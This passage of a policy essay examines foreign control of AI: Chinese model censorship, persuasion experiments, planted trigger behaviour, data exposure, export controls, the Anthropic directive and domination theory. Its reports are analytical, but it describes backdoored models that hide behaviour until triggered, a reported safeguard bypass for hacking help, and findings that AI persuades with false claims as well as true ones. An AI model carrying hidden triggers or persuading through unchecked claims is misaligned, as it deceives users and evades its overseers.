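More thorough methods change the weights, as Perplexity did with R1. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes another approach, in which engineers find the parameters most closely tied to censorship and edit or remove them. The engineers reported that the model then answered sensitive questions and kept most of its ability on standard tests. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies internal patterns in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that correspond to alignment with the Chinese government, and describes a test that strengthens or weakens them to see how the answers change.

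Users of a hosted service can't do any of this. They can't even tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter the supplier put in front of it.

Openness therefore protects users who have skilled engineers and know which subjects to check. Most people would know to test a Chinese model on Tiananmen Square, but few would think to check how it describes a port contract in Peru. If the model left out the risks to Peru, its answer would still look normal.

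### How well AI persuades

A supplier could go beyond omissions and have its model argue for a position. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in Science in 2025 by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, tested what makes such arguments persuasive. The experiments involved almost 77,000 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions did so by up to 27%. Both also tended to make the model less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one percentage point to the effect.

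Developers control a model's training, and in a hosted service they also write instructions that users don't see, which supports the second step of the argument. But special training made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so a political party or a poor country's government could build a persuasive model without owning a leading laboratory.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well American models and skilled people persuade. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

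| Persuader | Extra shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The debaters after about eight hours of coaching on the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the average AI.

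The AI was more persuasive than the coached debaters mainly because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders had made more false claims.

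AI also changed what people did with small sums. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more, and those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave 7 pence more.

These effects mostly wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect after four and a half months.

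The experimental setting could make AI look more or less persuasive than it would be in everyday use. The participants were paid volunteers who read a stranger's arguments for a quarter of an hour, which few voters would do. They also had no reason to think a foreign government was behind the messages. On the other hand, they had only a few conversations, while someone who uses an assistant every day for years may come to trust it as they would a colleague. Nobody knows whether small effects add up over that time or keep fading.

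In both studies, the researchers told their models to persuade. Neither study shows that any company or government secretly gives such instructions to a general-purpose assistant. A supplier that did so would take a large risk, because one leaked instruction or employee who talked could expose it.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe a less obvious way an AI supplier could influence an election. If both sides used the best AI to win votes, the supplier could help one side by letting its model argue for some positions and refuse to argue for others. A campaign would notice the refusals, but if it had sacked its human canvassers, it might not be able to replace the AI before polling day.

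### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

Researchers have shown that a developer can train a model to behave normally until a particular input triggers hidden behaviour, and that ordinary safety training may not remove it. There is no well-documented public case of anyone planting such behaviour in a released Chinese model.

The closest example comes from the American security firm CrowdStrike, which tested the open-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. About 19% of the code the model wrote in ordinary tests had serious security flaws. This rose to about 27% when CrowdStrike told it the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The firm thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had done this on purpose and suggested that it might be an unintended side effect of political training. A Tibetan organisation using the model would still end up with less secure software.

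The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none exists. Naseh and colleagues found R1's stock answers easily because they knew which topics Chinese censors care about, but a secret trigger could be a phrase or date that nobody would think to test. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 tested whether outsiders could hijack the model, not whether its developer had planted something in it.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and search it for hidden behaviour for years, and the developer can't remove anything it planted from those copies. The supplier of a hosted model could add a hidden trigger and remove it days later. If hidden behaviour is the main worry, a hosted model from any country is harder to trust than a downloaded one.

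### What users reveal

The House Select Committee on the CCP, in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), accused the DeepSeek app of sending users' data to China. DeepSeek had disclosed in its privacy policy that it stored the data there, and a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to support intelligence work. In April 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had also sent the text of users' questions, without their consent, to a company owned by ByteDance. This is good evidence that the Chinese government could get the conversations, but it doesn't show that the government has read them.

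Only the version DeepSeek hosts carries this risk. A bank that runs the model on its own computers sends DeepSeek nothing, and one that uses it through Microsoft's cloud has to trust Microsoft. American services carry a similar risk for foreigners, because US law lets intelligence agencies demand foreigners' communications from American companies, though courts and journalists might make that power safer.

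The data would probably give a supplier little help in persuading people, since Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that personal tailoring made messages only slightly more persuasive. The greater danger is probably ordinary spying. A trade official who asks a chatbot to improve a negotiating plan has told the supplier what his government will accept. A politician who asks it about an illness or an affair has given the supplier the means to blackmail him. People have long used stolen letters and emails this way, and it is reasonable to expect the same of chatbot records, though no public case shows a government doing so.

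### The order against "woke AI"

The US government also tries to influence models' answers about politics. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Under the order, developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion a destructive ideology. A supplier that loses a contract for breaking these rules may have to pay for removing the system.

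The US order is far milder than China's rule. It applies only to federal purchases, so a company can ignore it by giving up those sales, and it doesn't forbid a model to criticise the president. China's rule applies to every service for the public, and a company that breaks it can lose the right to operate. But American developers sell much the same models to federal agencies and everyone else, so a change made to comply with the order could also affect users abroad. It is unclear whether the order has changed any model's answers.

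The order also depends on officials being able to recognise neutrality, which Buyl and colleagues have reason to doubt. An official who considers diversity programmes an ideology and one who considers them basic fairness would disagree about which model is neutral.

### Owners who changed a chatbot's politics

The clearest public cases of a controller changing a chatbot's politics are American, and Waight and colleagues mention two. In 2024, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate images, such as Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniform. Google had overdone its attempt to show a range of people. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or software. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

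Grok changed again two months later. Musk had complained that it repeated the views of mainstream media, and xAI told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. The company removed the instruction and apologised.

These cases show how easily the operator of a hosted chatbot can change its politics. xAI did so with a few lines of text and no new training, and every user got the new version at once.

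Users spotted the changes to Grok almost immediately because the results were absurd and its answers appear publicly on X. A supplier that slightly biased private answers would be much harder to catch, so the known cases are probably the least subtle.

### Influence demonstrated and influence inferred

The people who control AI systems in the US and China have changed what their models say. AI can also change people's minds when it is set up to persuade. But hardly anyone has measured how a slanted but otherwise ordinary assistant affects its users.

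One study, *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) by Yujin Potter and colleagues, comes close to answering this question. In it, 935 American voters discussed the presidential candidates with three American models that leaned towards Joe Biden but hadn't been told to persuade anyone. Biden's lead among the participants grew sizeably, from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, but the researchers had asked people to talk about the election and measured the result straight afterwards.

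There is no comparable study of Chinese models. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that as Chinese models spread, they will entrench Beijing's narratives in other countries. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) says the Chinese Communist Party treats these systems as instruments of political control. Both may be right about the party's aims, but the effect on foreign users is still an inference.

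CAISI's figures suggest the effect is small so far, at least in languages other than Chinese. Suppose someone in Kenya asks DeepSeek V3.1 one question about Chinese politics every week, in English. At a rate of 5%, she would get two or three misleading answers a year that match the Chinese Communist Party's claims. An American model would give her one or two. The true numbers are probably lower, since CAISI chose questions likely to bring out such answers. They could rise quickly if Beijing ordered developers to target foreign users, which it has the legal power to do.

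Researchers could test this directly in a trial that gives several thousand Kenyans a free assistant for a year, half of them a Chinese model and half an American one, and compares how their views of both countries change. Even a null result would apply only to that year's models, but it would be better evidence than either side now has.

Influence over decisions may matter more than influence over opinions, but there is even less evidence about it. A ministry might, for example, use a Chinese model to summarise bids from Huawei and its Swedish competitor Ericsson. If the summaries slightly favoured Huawei, the ministry might choose a different network without anyone there changing their mind about China. Staff who had stopped reading the bids themselves would be unlikely to notice. Supporters of AI dominance mean something close to this by "subservience", but nobody has shown that it happens.

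The ministry could check for this bias using the method of Liu and colleagues. It would swap the two companies' names, run the same bids again and see whether the summaries changed. The test would take an afternoon and work on both a hosted American model and a downloaded Chinese one. It would miss a bias that appeared only under rare conditions, and the ministry would have to repeat it whenever the supplier updated the model.

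## What a supplier can do to countries that depend on its AI

A ministry can test a foreign model for slanted answers, but it can't test whether the supplier will still offer that model next month. Most governments face this uncertainty because most countries use AI made in the United States or China. American dominance, like Chinese dominance, would leave these countries under foreign control.

### Watching a network and cutting others off

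The standard account of this kind of power is *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), which starts from how networks grow. A bank joins the messaging system that other banks already use, which gives the next bank a stronger reason to join. After some years, nearly all the traffic passes through a few hubs, most of them in rich countries, above all the United States.

A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see every inmate. The government can also shut others out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require laws and agencies that let the government give the hub orders. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States and its allies could both watch bank messages and shut others out of the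 system that carries them. They thought Washington could only watch internet traffic, because it had no domestic institutions for cutting another state off from the internet.

Countries that build a shared system to avoid depending on one supplier may find that the supplier's government can still use it, as the history of bank messaging shows. In the 1970s an American bank, now called Citibank, developed a messaging system that it hoped others would adopt. Its European and American competitors feared depending on it, so they built a shared system, SWIFT, based in Belgium. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions that the US government had pressed for.

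Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, sets three conditions for a chokepoint: one country or a close alliance has a near monopoly, customers can't find substitutes quickly, and a cut-off hurts them far more than it hurts the supplier. A large market share alone isn't enough. China made about three-quarters of the medical masks that America imported in January 2020, and its export curbs emptied American shelves. But masks are easy to make, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95s.

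The layers of the AI stack differ in what a supplier's government could do with them.

| Layer | What it could watch | What it could cut off | What would keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Little, unless the chips report their location | New sales, repairs and software support | Installed chips, for years |
| Cloud services | Stored files and activity, unless the customer alone holds the encryption keys | The whole service, within hours | Whatever the customer had copied elsewhere |
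| Hosted models | The questions and answers that the supplier keeps | The model, within hours | Rival models, after some rework |
| Open-weight models on the user's own machines | Nothing | Later versions | The downloaded version, indefinitely |

Chips come closest to meeting Fishman's conditions. Nvidia has more than 85% of the market for AI chips, and its main competitors outside China are also American. In cloud services, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle together hold over 70% of the world market. That is below the roughly 90% that Fishman finds in the chokepoints the US and China use most, but all four answer to the US government. A ministry may also need years to move its systems elsewhere. Hosted models are a weak chokepoint as long as several good ones are available from different countries.

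### Chip licences by country

The United States has already used chip export controls to change a foreign buyer's behaviour. In 2023 it began requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to the Gulf. That December the head of G42, the leading AI company in Abu Dhabi, told the *Financial Times* that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 four months later. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

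G42 gave up one supplier to keep a better one and did well out of it, so this was a hard bargain rather than subservience. But it is still the clearest known case of a government, here the US government, using the supply of AI to get its way abroad.

Other countries have found American policy hard to predict. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy as many chips as they liked, China and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none, and all other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and India, faced limits. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply. The November 2026 rule on remote access then added licence requirements for five countries, including Brazil and Malaysia. A Brazilian official planning a national data centre would have had to redo the plan three times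 in under two years.

### The Anthropic directive

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. The order covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic gives its account in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

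CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Fable 5 had been open to the public, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, had gone to a smaller group. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

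A US official confirmed the order, but most of what is known about the reasons for it comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making them look weak. The company wrote that the letter gave no details, but that it understood officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping hackers. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same.

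The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic announced that it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Foreign customers had been without the models for 18 days.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The United States therefore has the legal mechanisms for hosted models that Farrell and Newman found missing for the internet. Officials needed neither a new law nor an ally's consent, and Anthropic complied the same day.

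However, the government doesn't seem to have asked any foreign country for anything in return. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the practice as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. The June order was instead a domestic safety decision that hit foreigners because they happened to be customers. But a supplier's government can harm a foreign customer, such as a hospital in Lisbon, without wanting anything from it, and the customer then has nothing to offer to make the harm stop.

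The damage was small because Fable 5 was only days old and customers could go back to an older model or use a competitor's. Greenberg Traurig saw the most trouble for companies that had built Anthropic's models into their products, especially if their software automatically switched to the newest version. The same order would do far more harm to a tax office that had run on one model for three years and no longer employed people who could do the work without it.

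### The International Criminal Court's email

In February 2025 President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. By May, Khan had lost access to his email and banks had frozen his accounts, according to the Associated Press report *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (PBS, 2025). He moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (Justice Info, *Life under sanctions*).

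Microsoft (2025) replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It said it had been talking with the court from February up to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official". In both versions, Khan lost his Microsoft account after the American sanctions and the rest of the court kept its service, but neither version establishes who disconnected him.

Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward told British MPs in February 2026 that the ICC, not Microsoft, had decided to cut Khan off (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy and asked Parliament to correct the record. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, the company still maintains that the ICC decided which users had access, so it is unclear how much it has conceded.

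Who disabled the account matters less to other institutions than it seems, because American sanctions forbid American companies to serve the person named in either case. Unlike the Anthropic directive, these sanctions were meant to pressure an international body, so they fit Drezner's definition. They affected only one man and left the court's other email running. In October 2025 the court was reported to be replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

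MPs on the committee worried that Washington might one day suspend cloud services to Britain as readily as it imposes tariffs. Milward thought it made no economic sense for America to cut off an ally that buys one of its greatest exports. The chair, Liam Byrne, replied, "They were threatening to invade Greenland." Milward also described some safeguards. Microsoft promises in its contracts to defend government customers in American courts, and it sells a version of its cloud that can run disconnected for a time. Customers can also add their own encryption, but this protects stored files better than it protects work done with AI, because a model normally has to process a question in unencrypted form to answer it.

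Nine months later, Britain experienced something like a cut-off on a small scale when Microsoft 365 failed worldwide on 13 November 2026. MPs and their staff lost email and other services until the evening, but debates went ahead because Parliament had prepared for such a failure, according to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Digital Service* (2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, was less reassured about the rest of the state. In the Science and Technology Committee's *Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages* (2026), she noted that the government had been unable to tell her committee how much it spent on digital services, or with whom. Unless the government knows who its suppliers are, it can't identify which of them could stop its work.

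### What a downloaded model still depends on

A supplier cannot delete a model that a ministry has downloaded to its own servers, so neither the June directive nor the Microsoft outage could have stopped one from running. A country that wants to avoid being cut off is therefore safer with a rival power's open-weight model, run on its own servers, than with a model hosted by a supplier in a friendly country.

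A Kenyan ministry that downloads a Chinese model still needs somewhere to run it. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, which take up about 500 gigabytes at four bits each. That is more than three Nvidia H200 chips can hold in memory, and in practice the ministry would buy a server with eight. It would then depend on China for the model and on America for the hardware. If it rented the server from Alibaba's cloud instead, Alibaba could switch the service off.

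A country that uses a model with published weights will also want the next version. A model's knowledge of the world stops when its training ends, and a two-year-old model may be poor at defending against hackers who use a new one. Developers who publish weights today can stop, and Alibaba already withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. Enrique Dans, a Spanish academic writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank on European policy, says development tools and security systems may also tie users of free Chinese models to Chinese companies. He thinks dependence is most effective when it "seems rational" because each purchase is the cheapest and most convenient option.

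Dans is right about how this could happen, but this kind of dependence is much weaker than dependence on a hosted service. If Alibaba stopped publishing models, the ministry could keep the old one running while it tested a replacement from France, America or another Chinese company. It would have months to adjust, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers had none. A country becomes more dependent when it buys the whole package from one supplier. Emily Weinstein of the USCC fears that China will offer poorer countries models together with cheap infrastructure that doesn't work with American systems, which she calls a "Huawei model on steroids", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. Washington's export programme also sells complete packages.

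### China's rare-earth controls

There is no well-known case of Beijing cutting a country off from a Chinese AI model, but it has used its control of materials used in hardware as leverage, more successfully than Washington has used its models. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of motors, hard drives and robots.

In April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks Ford had to stop production at a Chicago factory for lack of magnets. In October China announced a much wider rule, modelled on American export controls. Companies anywhere would have needed Chinese permission to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the products' value. Officials would have decided case by case whether to allow exports of materials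 for making advanced chips.

Trump and Xi then met in South Korea, and China suspended the October rule for a year. In return, the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a rule that extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. China had gained a bargaining advantage in Drezner's sense.

Fishman's figures show why the threat worked. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Researchers at the US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30% of the American supply of neodymium, one of these rare earths, would cost the United States 2.2% of its GDP, or more than $600 billion. Withdrawing an AI model would do nowhere near as much damage relative to the supplier's revenue, because a customer can usually have another model running within days. In Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, Farrell summarises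 his and Newman's newer argument that America has to prepare for a world in which other powers also have chokepoints.

For countries that depend on both powers, the episode weakens the argument that Chinese suppliers are safer because Chinese models are open. Beijing has been generous with models, where China is behind, but has tightly controlled the layer where it has a near monopoly. If Chinese companies ever took the lead in models, they might publish fewer of them.

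### Who uses whose AI

American companies dominate hosted AI, and Chinese companies are ahead in open-weight models. The best public counts are about a year old, and each covers only part of the market.

Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face found that models from Chinese developers made up 17.1% of open-model downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, just ahead of American models at 15.8%. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one copy may serve a million people or none. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models, counted the text those models processed. Chinese open-weight models handled about 13% of it over the year to November 2025 and nearly 30% in their best weeks.

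Large companies were more cautious about using Chinese models. The investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed American businesses in late 2025 and estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of those businesses' use of models through programming interfaces, while Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 1%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and its survey undercounts companies that run models on their own machines. Some well-known firms do use Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that its customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

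Outside America, the use of Chinese models varies with politics and price. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 56% of the chatbot market in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, where American services are restricted or absent. It also estimated that Africans used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. AI Singapore, a state programme that adapts models to South-East Asian languages, built a 2025 version of its own model on Qwen after using American models for earlier versions.

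Cloud services are more lopsided. The research firm Synergy estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of the European market and all European providers together about 15%. According to Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance is in the United States.

The June directive may have moved some customers towards China. Days after Anthropic switched off Fable 5, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2, a strong model that anyone could download, and the company's shares rose by as much as 48%. Axios quotes Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, who expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin". No one has yet published a count of how many customers switched.

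### Europe, India and the Gulf

Governments that seek more independence want enough AI of their own to keep working, and to bargain, if a supplier proves unreliable. Most don't intend to build everything themselves.

The European Union renewed its call for digital sovereignty after the June directive. European governments are paying for domestic technology, replacing American software in sensitive agencies and building clouds out of reach of American law. The EU also plans up to five "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Chatham House cites an estimate that these and France's own projects would provide perhaps 2% of the world's compute in 2027. The chips will mostly come from Nvidia, so Europe will still depend on American hardware even if it relies less on American clouds.

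In 2024, India's government approved a national AI programme worth about $1.25 billion. The programme subsidises chip rental for Indian researchers and start-ups and has backed companies such as Sarvam AI to train models in Indian languages. In February 2026, India joined Pax Silica, the American-led group for AI and chip supply chains. It seems to want American hardware, Indian models and freedom to deal with both the United States and China.

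The Gulf states have more money but fewer options, because their plans for huge data centres depend on American licences. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that his country sought "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". One example is K2 Think, a reasoning model that an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released in September 2025. They built it on Alibaba's Qwen and ran it on chips from the American company Cerebras.

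### Customers or partners

Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that Trump's AI Action Plan treats the rest of the world as a market that China will supply with the full range of AI technology if America doesn't. It expects the plan's export packages to tie allies to American AI as Microsoft Office tied offices to Microsoft. But it sees an opportunity in the plan's support for American open-weight models, which countries like Britain could build on without offending Washington.

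The American government rejects the idea that allies need their own systems. According to Axios, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and announced that 35 countries had signed a declaration on AI with the United States. A government gives up little by signing, and several signatories may well be pursuing sovereignty at the same time, as India and the UAE are.

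In the Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026), Jake Sotiriadis, a retired US Air Force intelligence officer, argues that downloading a model's weights doesn't give a country sovereignty, which also requires control of data, compute, updates, security and legal jurisdiction. He says a country that runs a Chinese model escapes Washington's reach but takes on the choices Beijing's system trained into the model. He thinks allies are safer with American suppliers because they work under the rule of law.

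The June directive gives this reply some support. Anthropic published the order and its objections the same evening, newspapers covered the story, and the restrictions ended in under three weeks. A Chinese company with a similar order from Beijing would probably have said much less. But the rule of law didn't prevent the shutdown. The company lost its foreign customers within hours, and those customers had no hearing. Sotiriadis partly concedes this, because he wants Washington to guarantee trusted countries "durable access" under clear rules, a guarantee they would hardly need if American jurisdiction already provided that access.

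A binding promise of that kind would help American AI abroad more than another attack on sovereignty. The drawback for Washington is that officials could no longer switch off a dangerous model for foreigners at short notice.

### The price of independence

The cost of independence depends almost entirely on how much independence a country wants. The figures below are rough illustrations for a country with 500,000 public employees and a GDP of $500 billion, about the size of Norway's economy.

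The cheapest option is to keep an open-weight model on government servers as a backup in case a foreign service fails. Suppose a government has about 500,000 employees and each needs 10,000 tokens of answers a day, or about 7,500 words. Over an eight-hour day, that is about 174,000 tokens a second. If a server with eight chips produces 5,000 tokens a second, a third of what DeepSeek reported for its own servers in 2025, the government would need 35 servers. Doubling that number to cover busy hours and breakdowns, at $350,000 per server, brings the hardware cost to about $25 million.

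| What the country buys | Rough cost | Share of one year's GDP | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A backup for government offices | $25 million, plus staff and buildings | 0.005% | Foreign chips and foreign open-weight models |
| A national data centre with 100,000 chips | $4–5 billion | About 1% | Foreign chips, and models unless it trains its own |
| A frontier model of its own | $25 billion or more, for each generation | 5% | Foreign chips, and a supply of scarce researchers |
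| A factory for advanced chips | $20 billion or more | 4% | Dutch machines, American design software |

The data-centre figure is based on the EU's budget of €20 billion for five gigafactories, and the frontier-model figure is based on the estimated cost of OpenAI's next model. Distillation and published research would let a country build a weaker model for far less. The estimate for the backup is the most uncertain, because AI agents that work by themselves for hours can use a hundred times as many tokens as an employee asking questions. That would raise the hardware bill to $2.5 billion.

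Independence can also do less visible harm by slowing a country's adoption of AI or leaving it with worse models. Milward told the MPs that the countries that gain most from a new technology are often those that put it to use fastest, and he advised Britain not to spend heavily on copying infrastructure and models. Microsoft has an interest in that advice because it would sell Britain the infrastructure, but a country that made its hospitals use a poor national model would still give patients worse care.

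The backup avoids most of this drawback, because staff can keep using the best foreign service until it fails. China built a similar backup for payments after America imposed sanctions on Russia in 2014, launching its own system to clear transactions in its currency. The system is still much smaller than SWIFT, but about 1,700 institutions now participate, and Fishman describes it as insurance that China could expand in a crisis.

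This kind of insurance works only if the government maintains it. Officials would have to keep their data in formats that more than one model can use, test each new open-weight model, and occasionally make a department work for a day without its usual supplier. They would also need enough people who can still do the work when neither system is running.

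## Is foreign control worse than control at home?

A country that keeps a backup model on government servers has less to fear from a foreign supplier switching off its AI. Its citizens then depend on a system that their own government controls. The third step of the argument against dependence is that this is better for them, because a rival power's influence is worse than influence from home. Whether that is true for a particular person depends on what each controller could do to them and who could stop it.

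### Four reasons to prefer control at home

Citizens have some power over their own government. An American who dislikes how Washington uses AI can vote against the people responsible, sue them or organise a protest, but she has no such power over Beijing. Foreigners lack the same power over Washington. In 2020 the US Supreme Court held that foreign organisations working abroad have no free-speech rights under the American constitution, so if a Kenyan newspaper lost its AI service because of what it had printed, it could not sue on free-speech grounds.

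A government also shares some interests with the people it governs. In a 1993 article, the economist Mancur Olson compared rulers to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. A bandit who stays and taxes the same villages every year does better if they prosper, so he protects them and leaves them enough seed to plant. Similarly, even a selfish government loses revenue if a bad AI system wrecks its own country's banks, while a foreign government loses much less.

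A rival may want to cause harm. In February 2024 American security agencies reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had broken into the networks of American water, energy and transport companies, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. This was ordinary hacking and didn't depend on selling anyone an AI model, but a government that prepares to cut off a rival's water would probably also use a model that ran the waterworks. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*, an essay from around 2023, argues that an attempt to strangle America is unlikely because many Chinese people make their living from trade with it. That is a good reason to expect restraint in peacetime, but it would count for less in a war over Taiwan.

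Control at home is also easier to reverse, but only while the government can lose an election. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church exposed years of illegal spying on Americans by the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA). In 1978 Congress created a special court to approve surveillance in intelligence cases. No American committee could investigate a Chinese agency that way. Under a dictatorship, however, control at home can be harder to escape. Spaniards lived under Franco for 36 years, whereas a company can replace a Chinese model within weeks.

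### Pettit on the kindly master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave is unfree even if his master is kind and never interferes with him. The master could still interfere whenever he liked, so the slave has to keep him in a good mood. On one common view, by contrast, the slave is free for as long as the master leaves him alone. Pettit calls the master's hold over the slave domination. One person dominates another when he can interfere in the other's choices and the other cannot control that power.

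Governments interfere with people all the time, but Pettit thinks they can do so without dominating them. People who share control over their government, through elections, courts and real chances to contest its decisions, can remain free under its laws. Under a test he later proposed, someone who loses out from a state decision, such as putting a rubbish dump near their house, should be able to regard it as bad luck and not as a sign that somebody in power is out to get them.

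By this standard, the rights to vote and sue protect Americans only if they work in practice. If officials can search a woman's chatbot history without a warrant and she has no way of finding out, they dominate her even if she voted for the president. A company that can secretly alter her chatbot's answers also dominates her, since Pettit applies the standard to private power as well as to the state.

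A foreign controller nearly always fails the test, because the people affected have no share in controlling it. Pettit extended the idea to whole countries in a 2010 article, *A Republican Law of Peoples*. On his view, a strong state that can interfere in a weak one at will dominates it, even if it never interferes. America's good intentions towards Kenya would therefore not rule out domination.

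Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of Pettit, think freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, a slave whose master will almost certainly stay kind has more real options than a slave whose master is cruel. Their focus on likelihood is useful here because Pettit's test can't be used to decide which of two unchecked controllers is worse. To compare them, we have to estimate how likely each is to try to harm someone, whether it could reach them, and whether anything would stop it. The numbers below are invented to show how these factors combine.

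| Controller | Chance that it tries, per year | Chance that it can reach her | Chance that nothing stops it | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival government | 20% | 10% | 100% | 2% |
| Home government, strong checks | 10% | 90% | 10% | 0.9% |
| Home government, weak checks | 10% | 90% | 50% | 4.5% |

In this example, the home government becomes the greater danger if domestic checks stop fewer than about 78% of its attempts. All harms count equally in this calculation. If the rival's attempts did three times as much damage, the home government would remain the lesser danger as long as domestic checks stopped at least a third of its attempts.

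### Police, courts and taxes

A home government can act against people far more easily than a foreign one can. If a Chinese official learned from a chatbot that a woman in Ohio cheated on her taxes, he could try to blackmail her, but he couldn't send anyone to arrest her. An American official could have her prosecuted, freeze her bank account and take away her passport.

American prosecutors already use chatbot records. In October 2025 they cited a man's questions to ChatGPT when they charged him with starting the blaze that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. That was an ordinary criminal case, and most people would want the police to have such evidence. A government trying to identify its critics could demand similar records from the same companies.

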